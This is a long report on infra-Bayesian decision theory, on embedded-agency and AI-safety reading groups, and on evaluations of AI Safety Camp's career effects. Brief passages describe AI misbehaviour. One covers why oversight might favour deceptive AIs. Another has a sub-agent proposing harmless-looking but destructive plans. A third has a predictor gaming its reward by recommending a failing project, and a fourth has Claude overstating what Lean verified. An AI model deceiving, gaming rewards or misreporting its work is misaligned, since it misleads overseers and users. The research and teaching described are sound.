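| Choice | Value if p = 0.4 | Value if p = 0.7 | Worst case | Value to a Bayesian with p = 0.55 |
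|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Bet on tails | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Take the sure payment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Let a fair coin of its own decide the bet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sure payment beats both simple bets in the worst case, while a Bayesian whose average estimate is 0.55 bets on heads. An agent can do better still by tossing a fair coin of its own to decide which way to bet, because it then wins half the time whatever p is. This works only if whoever controls the first coin can't predict the second.

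In effect, the agent is playing against an opponent who always picks the worst p. Kosoy and Appel call this opponent Murphy. Readers asked whether someone could drain such an agent's money with a series of bets, since standard arguments suggest that this can happen to anyone who isn't a Bayesian. The reply was that an agent with access to unpredictable random numbers behaves like one particular Bayesian. In the coin example, this Bayesian believes that p is exactly 0.5. He considers all the bets equally good, so he might always choose heads, which guarantees only 0.4, whereas the infra-Bayesian rule requires the mixed bet.

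Preferring a certain 0.5 to an expected 0.55 makes sense if a bookmaker who studied the agent first chose the coin. If the coin is just an old bent one, and 0.55 is a fair estimate of its bias, this caution lowers the expected payoff. A newsletter writer who summarised the theory in 2021 couldn't see why it had to use worst-case reasoning in particular. Kosoy answered that worst-case reasoning provides guarantees, which best-case reasoning can't do.

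### What the full theory adds

The coin example involves no learning. In the full theory, the agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which is a set, and gives them ordinary weights. The value of a policy is

V(π) = Σ w(h) · (worst case of π under h), summed over the hypotheses h.

If the hypotheses are learnable and the true world fits one of them, an agent that cares enough about the distant future gets at least what that hypothesis guarantees. The agent doesn't need to have considered the true world in detail.

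Weighting the hypotheses also keeps the agent from being paralysed by possible disasters, because a hypothesis affects its choice only if some policies are worth more than others under that hypothesis. One reader worried about an agent at a slot machine that can't rule out a meteor coming through the ceiling. If the agent gives 5 per cent weight to a hypothesis under which every policy is worth zero, that hypothesis adds zero to every policy's total, and the agent plays as usual.

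Inside a single set, though, the agent may never learn. Aryal and colleagues, who built the first working infra-Bayesian learner, gave it two slot machines whose odds could change every round. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always played the second machine, even if the first had been paying better, because an adversary might have been baiting it. (A Bayesian who thought all the permitted odds equally likely would also choose the second machine, so this test shows how the agent works more than that it is superior.)

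Updating on evidence is harder. Suppose an agent receives 1 unless a warning light comes on. If it does, the agent chooses between a sealed box and a guaranteed 0.3. The agent's set contains two distributions, A and B. Under A, the light comes on half the time, and the box then holds 1. Under B, the light comes on 1% of the time, and the box is then empty.

| Plan for when the light comes on | Value under A | Value under B | Worst case |
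|---|---|---|---|
| Open the box | 0.5 + 0.5 · 1 = 1 | 0.99 + 0.01 · 0 = 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Take 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.65 | 0.99 + 0.01 · 0.3 = 0.993 | 0.65 |

Beforehand, the agent plans to open the box. If it applies Bayes's rule to A and B separately when the light comes on, the box is worth 1 under A and 0 under B. The worst case is now 0, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the 0.3. That worst case comes from B, which the light has just made less plausible.

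Kosoy and Appel fixed this by attaching two numbers to each distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. The value of a reward f is then

λ · E<sub>μ</sub>[f] + b.

The scale is the probability that the distribution gave to the evidence, and the offset is the value contributed by the outcomes that didn't happen. After the light comes on, A has λ = 0.5 and b = 0.5, while B has λ = 0.01 and b = 0.99. These give the same totals as in the table, so the agent opens the box as planned. A final rescaling doesn't change the ranking. If the set has only one member, the procedure reduces to Bayes's rule.

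An agent that updates in this way keeps to its earlier plans, like the updateless agents in Demski's work on trust. It can also handle Newcomb's problem, using the Nirvana trick. The agent considers one world for each possible prediction, and imagines an infinite reward in any world where the prediction is wrong. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 or infinity, and taking both is worth $1,000 or infinity. Because the agent judges each choice by its worst case, it ignores the infinities and takes one box.

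This looks like cheating, and Appel at first considered it a hack that happened to work. He later found that it follows directly from a more elegant version of the mathematics. Kosoy told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that the theory solves at least "a very large class" of such problems in a completely formal way.

### An afternoon with the podcast

That interview came out on 10 March 2021 and was easier to discuss than the posts. Forum members met on Zoom to discuss it one Sunday soon afterwards. The date was probably 28 March, because the clocks changed that day and someone nearly got the time wrong as a result. They spent the first half hour listening to the episode or reading the transcript, and the next hour and a half discussing it. Anyone could come without applying or preparing, and people who already knew the episode could arrive half an hour late. There is no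 public attendance figure.

The participants kept a shared document of things that confused them and posted many of these in the event's comments. Kosoy and Appel evidently wrote some of the answers. The questions were often basic. One person asked how intervals of probabilities could help describe only part of the world, and admitted, "The 8 posts of math were scary and I didn't read them." Another asked what it feels like to be an infra-Bayesian and was told to imagine Murphy trying to ruin every plan.

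The discussion clearly corrected a mistake in at least one case. A participant doubted the example with the string of digits, arguing that a Bayesian learner that favours short programs should soon learn that every second digit is 0. But the learner's programs have to produce the entire string, so each one must contain a list of all the unpredictable digits so far. Compared with that list, "the other digits are always 0" is hardly any shorter than "the other digits are 0 until now and 1 from here on". The participant accepted this and promised to go back to the original posts and report on what infra-Bayesianism does instead.

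Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, also joined in, explaining that he hadn't asked Kosoy how an agent learns such a hypothesis because he "didn't understand infra-Bayesian learning theory and was too afraid to ask". The newsletter writer, however, credited the interview with finally making the posts clear enough to summarise.

It is unclear whether a regular study group grew out of this. One commenter had been invited to a chat server called MIRIxDiscord, apparently in connection with the event, and wrote to Appel about it. No public record shows who belonged to the server, how often they met, or whether they studied infra-Bayesianism there.

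### The exercise sheet of 2022

Appel believed people would learn more from inventing the theory themselves than from reading it. He had written a set of exercises for this, modelled on Garrabrant's fixed-point problems, and hoped a group would work through them one sheet at a time. But few people had tried them all, so he couldn't tell how difficult they were.

*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) presented the first sheet on 1 September. Appel posts as Diffractor. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen had added definitions, commentary and proof sketches as part of a project at SERI, a Stanford initiative on existential risks. Several people tested the problems, most prominently Viktoria Malyasova.

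The sheet leads up to what Appel calls the Fundamental Theorem of Inframeasures. Imagine that an agent only reveals how much each bet is worth to it. The theorem says when these values could have come from a worst case over some set. There are four main conditions:

- Raising a payoff never makes a bet worth less.
- If no payoff changes by more than some amount, neither does the value of the bet.
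- A bet that always pays 0 is worth at least 0.
- A mixture of two bets is worth at least the corresponding average of their separate values.

The coin example illustrates the last condition. Betting on heads is worth 0.4 and betting on tails is worth 0.3, which averages to 0.35, but an even mixture of the two bets is worth 0.5.

The exercises start with graphs. A curve that bends downwards, like a hill, is the minimum of the straight lines lying above it, because at each point the lowest of these lines touches the curve. In the theorem, bets replace the points, and distributions, each with its own λ and b, replace the lines. One reader who had worked through the problems only noticed at the end what they had been about, and wrote, "Oh hey, worst case selection! That's neat."

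Anyone could do the exercises, at any time. The comments under *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* are the best surviving evidence that anyone did. One reader posted solutions to nearly all of the seven problems, skipping those that seemed repetitive, and another put a complete set on a blog and asked people to find mistakes. That is a small number of solutions, but more than most reading groups leave. A third reader offered a shorter proof of one step, and readers also corrected the sheet's definition of a vector space, which had left out a condition.

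One commenter suggested that people without a mathematical background should first learn how to write a proof, because otherwise they might get stuck or "think they've proven something when they really haven't". Another asked for a list of open problems and thought that peer-reviewed papers would attract more researchers.

Appel expected to publish further sheets, even if unpolished, but LessWrong lists no second part. Three weeks after the first part appeared, Parker and Garrod finished a series of beginner-friendly videos. Readers gave the series 140 points and the exercises 62, but upvotes don't measure learning, and watching and upvoting a video takes much less effort than proving a theorem.

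### A course with an entrance test

Gergely Szucs announced the Learning Theory Online Course in January 2025 and organised it with Alex Flint. Szucs has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and had by then worked with Kosoy for two years. The course required much more commitment. It ran for six weeks, from the week of 17 March to the week of 21 April, and participants were to spend four hours a week on it: one on a video lecture, one on a discussion and two on problems.

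Applicants didn't need a degree, but they needed the skill of a mathematics graduate. They had to submit written answers to an entry test with one fairly simple question and one hard one, and partial answers were welcome. Szucs (Yegreg on the forum) closed applications on 1 March to leave time to choose a group of similar ability.

Each participant paid $200. A grant from ARIA allowed the organisers to refund $25 for each week attended and another $50 for completing the course, so students who attended every week and finished got all their money back. In reply to a reader's question, the organisers said the refunds were meant to discourage people from signing up and not finishing.

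The trial course covered only the first stretch of a long route to infra-Bayesianism. Its subject was classical learning theory, which asks, for instance, how much evidence a learner needs. To estimate a coin's bias to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, a standard bound says that

ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 0.05²) ≈ 738 tosses

are enough. The bound assumes that the bias stays the same. If it can change arbitrarily at every toss, no number of tosses is enough, and a student has a reason to want the newer theory.

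The organisers reported "a very promising number of submissions" but did not publish that number or say how many people were admitted, attended or finished. They must know, since the refunds depended on it. Participants don't seem to have written publicly about the course either.

People who couldn't join, including one who thought their mathematics wasn't good enough to get in, had asked for recordings. Kosoy (2025) provided them on 2 October in *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers*, along with lecture notes, the homework and recordings of the discussions. There were no plans for another round. She recommended her track in a fellowship programme to those who felt ready to start research.

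The background reading has improved as well. Gelb's five-part sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which she began in May 2025, first reviews ordinary reinforcement learning, then repeats its definitions with credal sets in place of single distributions. The fourth part shows how an agent can safely ignore detail. For example, a delivery robot might merge "clear road" and "busy road" into one state, from which it arrives on time with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. It loses some precision but can still guarantee at least a 0.5 chance of arriving on time. Only the last part introduces scales and offsets. It also returns to Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles, in versions that the agent faces repeatedly, and ends with a theorem that holds only under a condition called pseudocausality, so the theory doesn't solve every such puzzle.

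Unlike the 2020 posts, Gelb's sequence starts from what a machine learning student already knows. There is no public record of a group reading it together.

### Readers and contributors

The open events seem to have led people mainly to read about infra-Bayesianism rather than contribute to it. Nobody who later published on the theory appears to have said they started with the podcast discussion or the exercise sheet. Some of the people around the exercises were already contributing. Malyasova had written about a related theorem in April 2022, and Larsen had posted an explanation of the theory that May. Malyasova, at least, stayed with the subject, and posted about learning in populations of mortal agents in March 2023.

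Mentored programmes have a better record. Szucs's first listed post came out of a research sprint at MATS in February 2023. He then worked on infra-Bayesian logic and on an interpretation of quantum mechanics before teaching the course. His doctorate had prepared him unusually well, however, so his output can't be credited to MATS alone. Hanna Gabor wrote about infra-Bayesian bargaining in May 2024, some months before she joined Demski's team at AISC10.

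The theory also attracted serious critics. David Matolcsi wrote a long and mostly critical review in early 2023. Two months later he argued that infra-Bayesianism leads naturally to a "monotonicity principle" that he considered a problem, and in 2025 Marcus Ogren posted a non-monotonic version of part of the theory. Another objection in the forum discussions was that even partial hypotheses would have to be impossibly detailed before an agent could do well with them. The theory's guarantee doesn't answer this objection, because a hypothesis vague enough to be true may guarantee the agent very little.

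For years hardly anyone tried to build an infra-Bayesian agent. *52. Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles* (2025), a post by an independent blogger, complains that leading researchers were "bizarrely uninterested in actual implementational details" and preferred to prove bounds. In ordinary probability theory, processing information and then deleting the result is equivalent to never having had the information. The blogger suspected that this might fail in infra-Bayesianism, where probabilities can add up to less than 1, and that the failure might explain why the theory copes with puzzles in which knowing more does harm. The blogger admits to having got no further than this guess.

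Half a year later, Aryal and colleagues had their working agent. Fourteen participants in the SPAR programme, at institutions from Buenos Aires to Zurich, built it under Paul Rapoport, who is almost certainly Demski's former student from AISC10. A workshop at a reinforcement learning conference accepted the paper.

Their most informative experiment again used two slot machines, one paying out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the agent had to learn which was which. In a risky world, the better machine also had a small chance of costing the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and instead prepared for the worst. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always took the option they thought best. Regret is the shortfall from ideal play, so lower is better.

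| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who believes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who believes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who believes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In dangerous surroundings, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with correct beliefs and far better than one with badly mistaken beliefs. In safe surroundings, it lost about a hundred times as much as the Bayesian, roughly the loss from playing ninety-nine rounds on the poorer machine. The experiment doesn't show which agent a designer should prefer, because that depends on how likely and how bad the traps are, which the designer is assumed not to know. The program also handles only small problems that require no planning ahead. Still, it is a concrete contribution from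 a remote team of people mostly new to the theory, working on a project with a mentor.

### Using AI for the mathematics

Kosoy and Appel don't seem to have published any account of using AI to learn, check or extend infra-Bayesianism. *What comes with cheap math?* is the closest thing from 2026, but it uses a different theory, logical induction, to study when one reasoner should trust another. Demski, who is almost certainly the writer, describes two months of work with Anson Berns, who had started coming to his online office hours. They sent each other raw AI conversations and AI-written summaries, and used Claude Opus 4.8 for most of the mathematics.

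He had Claude check everything in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, but he hadn't read the Lean code or even its theorem statements. Instead, he questioned Claude about them and studied the arguments in ordinary mathematical prose. Several times this revealed large gaps between Claude's account of what it had proved and what Lean had verified. He couldn't say whether the work went faster than before, but for the first time he felt he could keep making progress.

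His main worry was about judging the assumptions. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that they describe anything real, and it is easy to get a result by adding another assumption. He had spent a couple of weeks going back over the results to understand them himself. Meanwhile, he published the conversations, summaries and meeting recordings so others could join in.

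Infra-Bayesianism would suit this way of working, since much of it consists of long proofs. AI could also help beginners who try Appel's exercises alone and can't tell whether their proofs are correct. No one seems to have reported trying either.

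## Embedded agency and the general alignment reading groups

*Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, is an informal survey of what is hard about being an agent inside the world. It suits discussion groups because it has few formulas and many puzzles, and Garrabrant and Demski are open about what still confuses them. People can argue about most of it after reading it once, whereas infra-Bayesianism takes practice with pencil and paper.

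### Four parts to argue about

Garrabrant and Demski divide embedded agency into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment, and warn that the four are closely connected. Each area contains at least one question that a reading group could discuss for an evening.

**Decision theory** is about what it means to choose when the choice is a fact about the world. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof that taking the $5 would pay more. If the program finds one, the agent takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

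1. Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. Both halves of P are then true. The agent took the $5 and got $5. It never takes the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this about itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, which also stops an agent from trusting all its own proofs, any sentence with this property is provable. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

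A group that rejects the logical "if" as the wrong tool has to find a better one. Making the agent slightly unsure of its situation often doesn't help. Making it try every action now and then can mislead it about what would happen if it took an action regularly. For example, someone applying for a job as a security guard might learn from a rare, random theft that stealing pays, but an interviewer who can read the applicant's character would still refuse to hire a habitual thief.

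**Embedded world-models** have to fit inside the agent, and they can also change what they describe. Suppose someone is mapping a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and deliberately build a different route. Any map that shows a single route will be wrong. If the road can go only left or right, the map can give each direction a 50 per cent chance, which is accurate if the builders toss a coin. A mathematical device called a reflective oracle extends this approach to agents that reason about one another, but it requires unlimited computing power. A reading group could discuss whether a map that gives only probabilities would be useful to a driver.

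**Robust delegation** covers successors and helpers that are more intelligent than whoever they serve. Garrabrant and Demski compare the helper to an adult trying to advance a toddler's goals. With a very capable AI, people would be in the toddler's position. Suppose the toddler wants to keep a snowman in the bedroom. The adult could explain melting, put the snowman in the freezer, or ask leading questions until the toddler wants something else. It isn't obvious which of these respects the toddler's goal.

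**Subsystem alignment** is the problem of keeping the parts of an agent from working against the whole. An agent that wants to save the world may need money, and might create a sub-agent that cares only about making it. The sub-agent could propose plans that look harmless and profitable but wreck the world for a bit more money. An agent could also create a sub-agent by accident, because a wide enough search for solutions may turn up something that does its own searching. To avoid this, the agent could search only among things it understands, and a reading group could debate how much ability it would lose by doing so.

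### The missing MIRIx records

MIRI encouraged people to start local groups, called MIRIx, to work on problems like these. MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* compares the alignment problem to a cube of iron one metre across. About 150 people together would be strong enough to lift it, but only about ten can get their hands on it at once. MIRI wanted to make the alignment problem accessible to more people, and didn't want to become the authority on how to think about embedded agency.

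The guide recommends beginning with one or two partners, choosing a schedule that suits them, and then inviting three to six new people and electing a president. It also recommends asking newcomers to contribute something, such as a ten-minute talk, because members feel little loyalty to groups that ask little of them. But it warns against "just read lots of papers" and recommends that members start from a list of their own questions. A chapter that followed this advice would be more like a small research group than a reading group. The guide also assumes that members meet in a shared room, with whiteboards and healthy snacks.

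There seems to be no public record of a MIRIx group meeting remotely, even on the MIRIxDiscord server, or of an online group devoted to *Embedded Agency*. Garrabrant and Demski were both guests of the AISafety.com reading group, but that doesn't show that its members read their essays. Private groups surely read them, since the text has been free online since 2018, but such groups have no reason to publish anything.

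Five more general groups left better records, though none of them seems to have published attendance figures or tested what its members learned.

| Group | Known dates | Meetings | Size | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, in forum comments | September 2014–March 2015 | 29 weekly posts | Unknown | All the posts and comments |
| AISafety.com, by video call | Early 2017 or before, to late 2025 or after | At least 328 planned | Unknown | Slides, videos of the summaries, a list of texts |
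| Oregon State, on Zoom under its second organiser | November 2021–spring 2022 or later | Weekly, number unknown | Unknown | Emails |
| Mechanism design, online | September 2022–October 2024 or later | 12 weekly, then at least 11 more listed | 5–8 planned | A reading list with comments |
| Key Phenomena in AI Risk, online | July–August 2023 and November 2023–January 2024 | 7 weeks, then 8 | 2–6 groups, then 6, of 4–8 people (planned) | The curriculum |

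### *Superintelligence* in 29 weeks

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, led readers through *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. She put up one post a week, and readers discussed it in the comments. LessWrong's *Reading Group* index lists such posts with the number of comments on each.

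| Posts | Dates | Average comments | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16 September–14 October | 147 | 109–233 |
| 6–10 | 21 October–18 November | 67 | 33–96 |
| 11–15 | 25 November–23 December | 41 | 28–51 |
| 16–20 | 30 December–27 January | 37 | 21–52 |
| 21–25 | 3 February–3 March | 40 | 11–98 |
| 26–29 | 10–31 March | 23 | 21–27 |

The posts drew 1,753 comments in all, 42 per cent of them in the first five weeks. Most of the decline had happened by the end of November. After that, the number of comments varied a lot by topic. A post on emulations and institutional design got 11 comments, and the next week's post got 98. That post was about coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

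However, the number of comments doesn't show how many people were reading, since two persistent readers can produce dozens. The votes suggest that many people probably kept reading after they stopped commenting. The average score fell by only a fifth, from 17.5 points for the second through fifth posts to 14 for the last four, while the average number of comments fell by more than four-fifths, from 125 to 23.

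The group held no meetings, but it still had trouble finding a posting time that suited participants in different time zones. One participant asked for a time better suited to Europe. Another doubted that any time would suit everyone and suggested 10 a.m. on Mondays in California, so that Europeans could comment first and Americans later. Grace mostly continued to post at 6 p.m. on Mondays in California, which is 3 a.m. on Tuesdays in Berlin.

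A written discussion can remain useful to people who didn't take part. When the AISafety.com group later worked through the same book, its host recommended the old comments to other readers.

### A host who does the preparation

That host was Søren Elverlin, who lives in Denmark. In *AI Safety Reading Group*, an invitation from early 2017, he wrote that he published slides before each weekly meeting and presented the article himself, so people could come without having read it. Some members may therefore know a text only through his summary.

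The format has hardly changed. People chat and introduce themselves, the host summarises the text, and then the group discusses it and chooses the next one. The summary takes about 20 minutes according to *AISafety.com Reading Group*, the group's profile on another forum, and about half an hour according to *AISafety.com Reading Group session 327*. The group posts Elverlin's presentations on YouTube, but apparently not the discussions.

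Session 327 was about a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September 2025. By then the group had met about once every ten days for more than eight years, counting from early 2017. In a comment under a second post called *AI Safety Reading Group*, Elverlin said the group had switched from weekly meetings to every other week. The announcement of session 327 gives a weekly time again, but AISafety.com's directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, lists the meetings as fortnightly.

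Elverlin doesn't seem to have explained publicly why the group has lasted. Having one committed host probably helped most. The guests may also have helped, since few people with ordinary jobs get to question such researchers. Besides Garrabrant and Demski, the guests included Vanessa Kosoy, Roman Yampolskiy and Paul Christiano.

A group can lose much of a discussion without a recording, as happened when Eric Drexler visited. Drexler, who had proposed building advanced AI as a collection of separate services, asked Elverlin not to upload one. When a reader wanted to know what Drexler had said, Elverlin shared his list of questions, and someone who had attended reconstructed a few answers. The attendee thought that Drexler, when asked whether AI tools tend to turn into agents, had answered a different question about centralised and distributed systems, but nobody else can check this without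 a recording.

*AISafety.com Reading Group session 328* announced that the host and a member called Petr would jointly present one chapter of the book at the next meeting. Petr had written a substantial critique of it, and the two had worked hard to understand each other but still disagreed about the conclusion. This is the best evidence from any of the five groups that members did more than listen.

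### Friday afternoons at Oregon State

The Oregon State University group began in person. Its page, AI Alignment Corvallis, describes a weekly discussion in an engineering building, followed by food, and now marks the group as inactive. The organiser, Alex Turner, also ran meetings on Zoom. In *AI alignment reading group*, he announced one on how a world with many AI systems could go wrong even if no single system is to blame.

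Quintin Pope took over the online meetings in November 2021. In *Meeting time for AI alignment reading group*, he set the first for Friday the 19th and invited anyone interested. He chose to start with a "short and optimistic" post arguing that powerful models may form a usable concept of human values on their own. The group also discussed John Wentworth's posts on selection theorems, which the modularity team at AISC6 was to work on, and a post on how cooperating agents should share influence over decisions.

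Of the organisers, Pope left the best account of a group in difficulty. *Alignment Reading Group Feedback*, an undated email, reports that attendance "has dropped off" and asks members whether the time or the subject was the problem. By then most of the texts were about interpretability. No reply appears in the public archive.

The meeting time was a problem. Pope surveyed members about it in *Meeting time for AI Alignment Reading group* (2021). In February he reported in *AI Alignment Reading Group* (2022) that no slot suited everyone, and moved the meeting an hour earlier. At the end of March, according to *Alignment Reading Group Scheduling* (2022), he and at least one other person could no longer come at the original time, so he sent another survey. As a result, the group returned to its original time, Friday at two, according to *Alignment Reading Group Meeting*. MIRI's guide warns against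 this and advises founders to choose a time that suits the core members and accept that others will miss some meetings.

Preparation was also a burden. One week, Pope wrote in *AI Alignment Reading Group Meeting* that he hadn't had time to find and analyse a good paper. He held the meeting anyway and offered to discuss his own new idea about where human values come from. By June 2023, AXRP was introducing him as a leading researcher behind shard theory, which compares the training of AI with how people learn over their lives. The idea he brought to the group was probably an early version of that theory. Explaining it to a friendly audience may have helped him, but there is no evidence that the group changed it, and he was already developing it in comments on LessWrong.

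### Applications and compulsory reading

Rubi Hudson, a doctoral student in economics, wanted a group that would lead to research. The group's subject was mechanism design, the study of rules that get people with different interests to produce a good result. In one kind of auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than the object is worth to them.

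Caspar Oesterheld, from the Newcomb team, suggested a paper of his that connects this to AI. Suppose an AI recommends one of two projects and is rewarded for predicting the outcome accurately. One project will certainly fail, and the other has a 60 per cent chance of success. The AI does best by recommending the project that will fail, because it can predict that outcome perfectly. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved that a sound reward scheme can depend only on the expected benefit the AI reports for the project it recommends and on how well that project turns out, so in effect the AI buys shares in the project. Hudson put the paper on the list for the third week.

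Hudson asked applicants to send a CV and commit about eight hours a week for twelve weeks, mostly for reading, and planned to remove anyone who repeatedly came unprepared. The total of almost 100 hours was more than AI Safety Camp required in 2024. In the eighth week, Hudson was still very pleased with the discussions. After the twelfth week, the group switched to monthly meetings open to anyone, though the public list has only eleven more entries up to October 2024, closer to one every two months. The group later became a seminar series called Principled Agents.

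According to Hudson's *Mechanism Design for AI Safety* (2023), most of the group's members were doctoral students or postdocs. Hudson invited about ten people, from inside or outside the group, to spend a weekend in Miami that March drafting a research agenda. Hudson evidently shared the camp founders' belief in finishing work in person. No agenda seems to have appeared. Cecilia Wood, who had commented on Hudson's original plan, is presumably the Cecilia Wood who joined Jeremy Gillen's team at the camp that month. The field is small, so the overlap may be a coincidence.

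The Key Phenomena course was less demanding and came closer to the concerns of *Embedded Agency*. *Announcing “Key Phenomena in AI Risk” (facilitated reading group)* (2023) offered newcomers from philosophy, biology and the social sciences seven weekly 90-minute calls, with at least two hours of reading between calls. TJ developed the curriculum with advice from Sahil Kulshrestha and others, and someone of the same name later co-led the AI 2037 project. One week covered why so many different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, and another covered why watching AIs closely might favour deceptive ones.

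The organisers chose participants partly by how much they would "counterfactually benefit", a criterion few programmes state so openly. They treated the first round as a test of whether to continue. *Announcing new round of "Key Phenomena in AI Risk" Reading Group* shows that they continued, made changes based on feedback, and hoped to run the group about three times a year. The second round had room for 18 to 42 participants, with a facilitator in every group. Enrolment and completion figures don't seem to be public.

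Another introductory course, which ran about ten online groups in the winter of 2023, lost many participants. Of 118 applicants, nearly all of whom had confirmed their place, 55 never came to a session. Weekly attendance fell from about 90 per cent to about 40 per cent by the eighth week. Thirty people completed the course, and fewer than five submitted a project. An application form doesn't guarantee attendance, although this course selected less strictly than Hudson did.

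### The groups of 2026

The weekly format is still popular, but some of the busiest groups now read about current models. AI Safety Evals Reading Group, which discusses how to test AI systems, keeps recordings and slides of most sessions. Its sign-up page, BlueDot Evals Reading Group, listed a schedule that ran to the end of October 2026. Many of the meetings had a different presenter, sometimes one of the paper's authors, which spreads the work that Pope had to do alone.

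Some smaller reading groups also cover theory. The AI Safety Philosophy Reading Group includes agency among its topics. Six or seven people meet with a facilitator for 90 minutes a week and are expected to do up to three hours of reading beforehand. Most weeks also include an optional session with a researcher. AI-Plans' *Weekly AI Alignment Paper Reading Groups* met on Discord for ten weeks and included agent foundations in a group on ethics. The event page shows that 52 people registered across all the groups, but it doesn't show how many chose the ethics group or came back after the first Friday.

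## Careers, cost and output: what the figures show

Nobody seems to have measured how the reading groups affected their members' careers. But the camp's organisers commissioned an assessment of the camp from Arb Research, a small consultancy, which concluded in January 2024 that 5 to 10 per cent of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

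### Eight people out of 101

The evaluators had two sources of data. They surveyed people from every edition and got 24 replies, from about a tenth of all participants. They also looked up the careers of 101 people from AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6, all of which ran online. (The camp's statistics give only 91 participants for those three editions, and the evaluators don't explain the difference.)

The evaluators looked for publications on AI or AI safety by each of the 101 people before and after the camp, ignoring the camp project and anything that grew out of it. Twenty-one people had published nothing before the camp and at least one thing afterwards. Some of them had already done research in AI or a related field, and might well have published anyway. Excluding these people, the evaluators found 8 who plausibly changed career because of the camp.

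This method undercounts publications by theory teams. Someone who spent three years developing a camp project, and published only on that, would count as having published nothing.

Four of the 24 survey respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, though the assessment elsewhere mentions five. Another eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Because people with strong feelings are more likely to answer surveys, the evaluators also calculated a very cautious rate of 4 out of 249, or 1.6 per cent, by assuming the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply.

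With a sample of 101, the true rate could be anywhere between about 4 and 15 per cent. Even that range assumes the camp caused all eight changes. People apply because they are already interested in AI safety, and the evaluators had no control group. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would make a good control group. AI Safety Camp had between 219 and 229 team applications a year from 2022 to 2024, so the organisers could probably find enough such applicants in their records.

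The evaluators also had close ties to the camp. Ellen lists Arb Research among the organisations that grew out of camp conversations. Arb's co-founder Gavin Leech was on a team at the first camp, and the assessment describes him as a typical researcher the camp produced. Misha Yagudin, one of the assessment's two authors, was on a team at the second. Ellen told critics that Leech had deliberately stayed out of the work and that the lead evaluator, Sam Holton, had no connection with the camp, but Ellen still thought readers should be somewhat sceptical of the result. Holton wrote that he had expected nearly everyone to be heading into AI safety already, and was surprised by how many people owed their position to the camp.

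There is no separate figure for theorists, and there are probably too few of them to give a useful one. The goal-directedness and modularity teams had seven members in total, so at a rate of 8 per cent the expected number of career changes would be about 0.6.

Individual accounts are more informative here. Lucius Bushnaq wrote in a comment on Ellen's 2025 fundraiser that without AISC6 he would probably have started working in AI safety at least a year later, and possibly not at all. The evaluators thought he was probably the most impactful of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. Two alumni outside theory estimated delays of at least a year and at least 18 months. These comments come from satisfied people trying to help the camp raise money, but they suggest that the camp often speeds up a career change that would have happened anyway, which a yes-or-no count of converts can't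 capture.

Ellen knew of 43 AI safety jobs that alumni had gone on to take. His list of positions also includes internships, among them the only position at MIRI, which was for years the main employer in agent foundations. Alex Altair's group Dovetail isn't on the list.

### The price of a new researcher

The cost calculation is simple:

cost per new researcher = yearly budget / (participants × conversion rate).

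The organisers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and the evaluators assumed 100 participants. The two middle rows of the table show the evaluators' four results. The other two rows use the same formula with the evaluators' most generous and most cautious counts.

| Who counts as a new researcher | Per 100 participants | Cost each at $60,000 a year | Cost each at $300,000 a year |
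|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who first published after the camp | 20.8 | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| Evaluators' upper estimate | 10 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| Evaluators' lower estimate | 5 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Only survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 1.6 | $37,000 | $187,000 |

When asking for money, the organisers quoted a range of $12,000 to $30,000, which covers only the two middle results. Their income has been closer to the smaller budget. According to Ellen, the tenth edition brought in $103,000, or about $660 for each of its 156 team members. If 5 to 10 per cent of them become researchers, that is $6,600 to $13,200 per new researcher.

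These sums leave out the participants' own time. If 100 people each put in the 140 hours that the camp expected in 2026, they would work 14,000 hours in total. At $25 an hour, the rate Dovetail paid its first fellows, that time would be worth $350,000, more than even the larger budget. The camp is cheap largely because its participants work for little or nothing, though their time isn't all lost, since they learn something and some of the research is useful.

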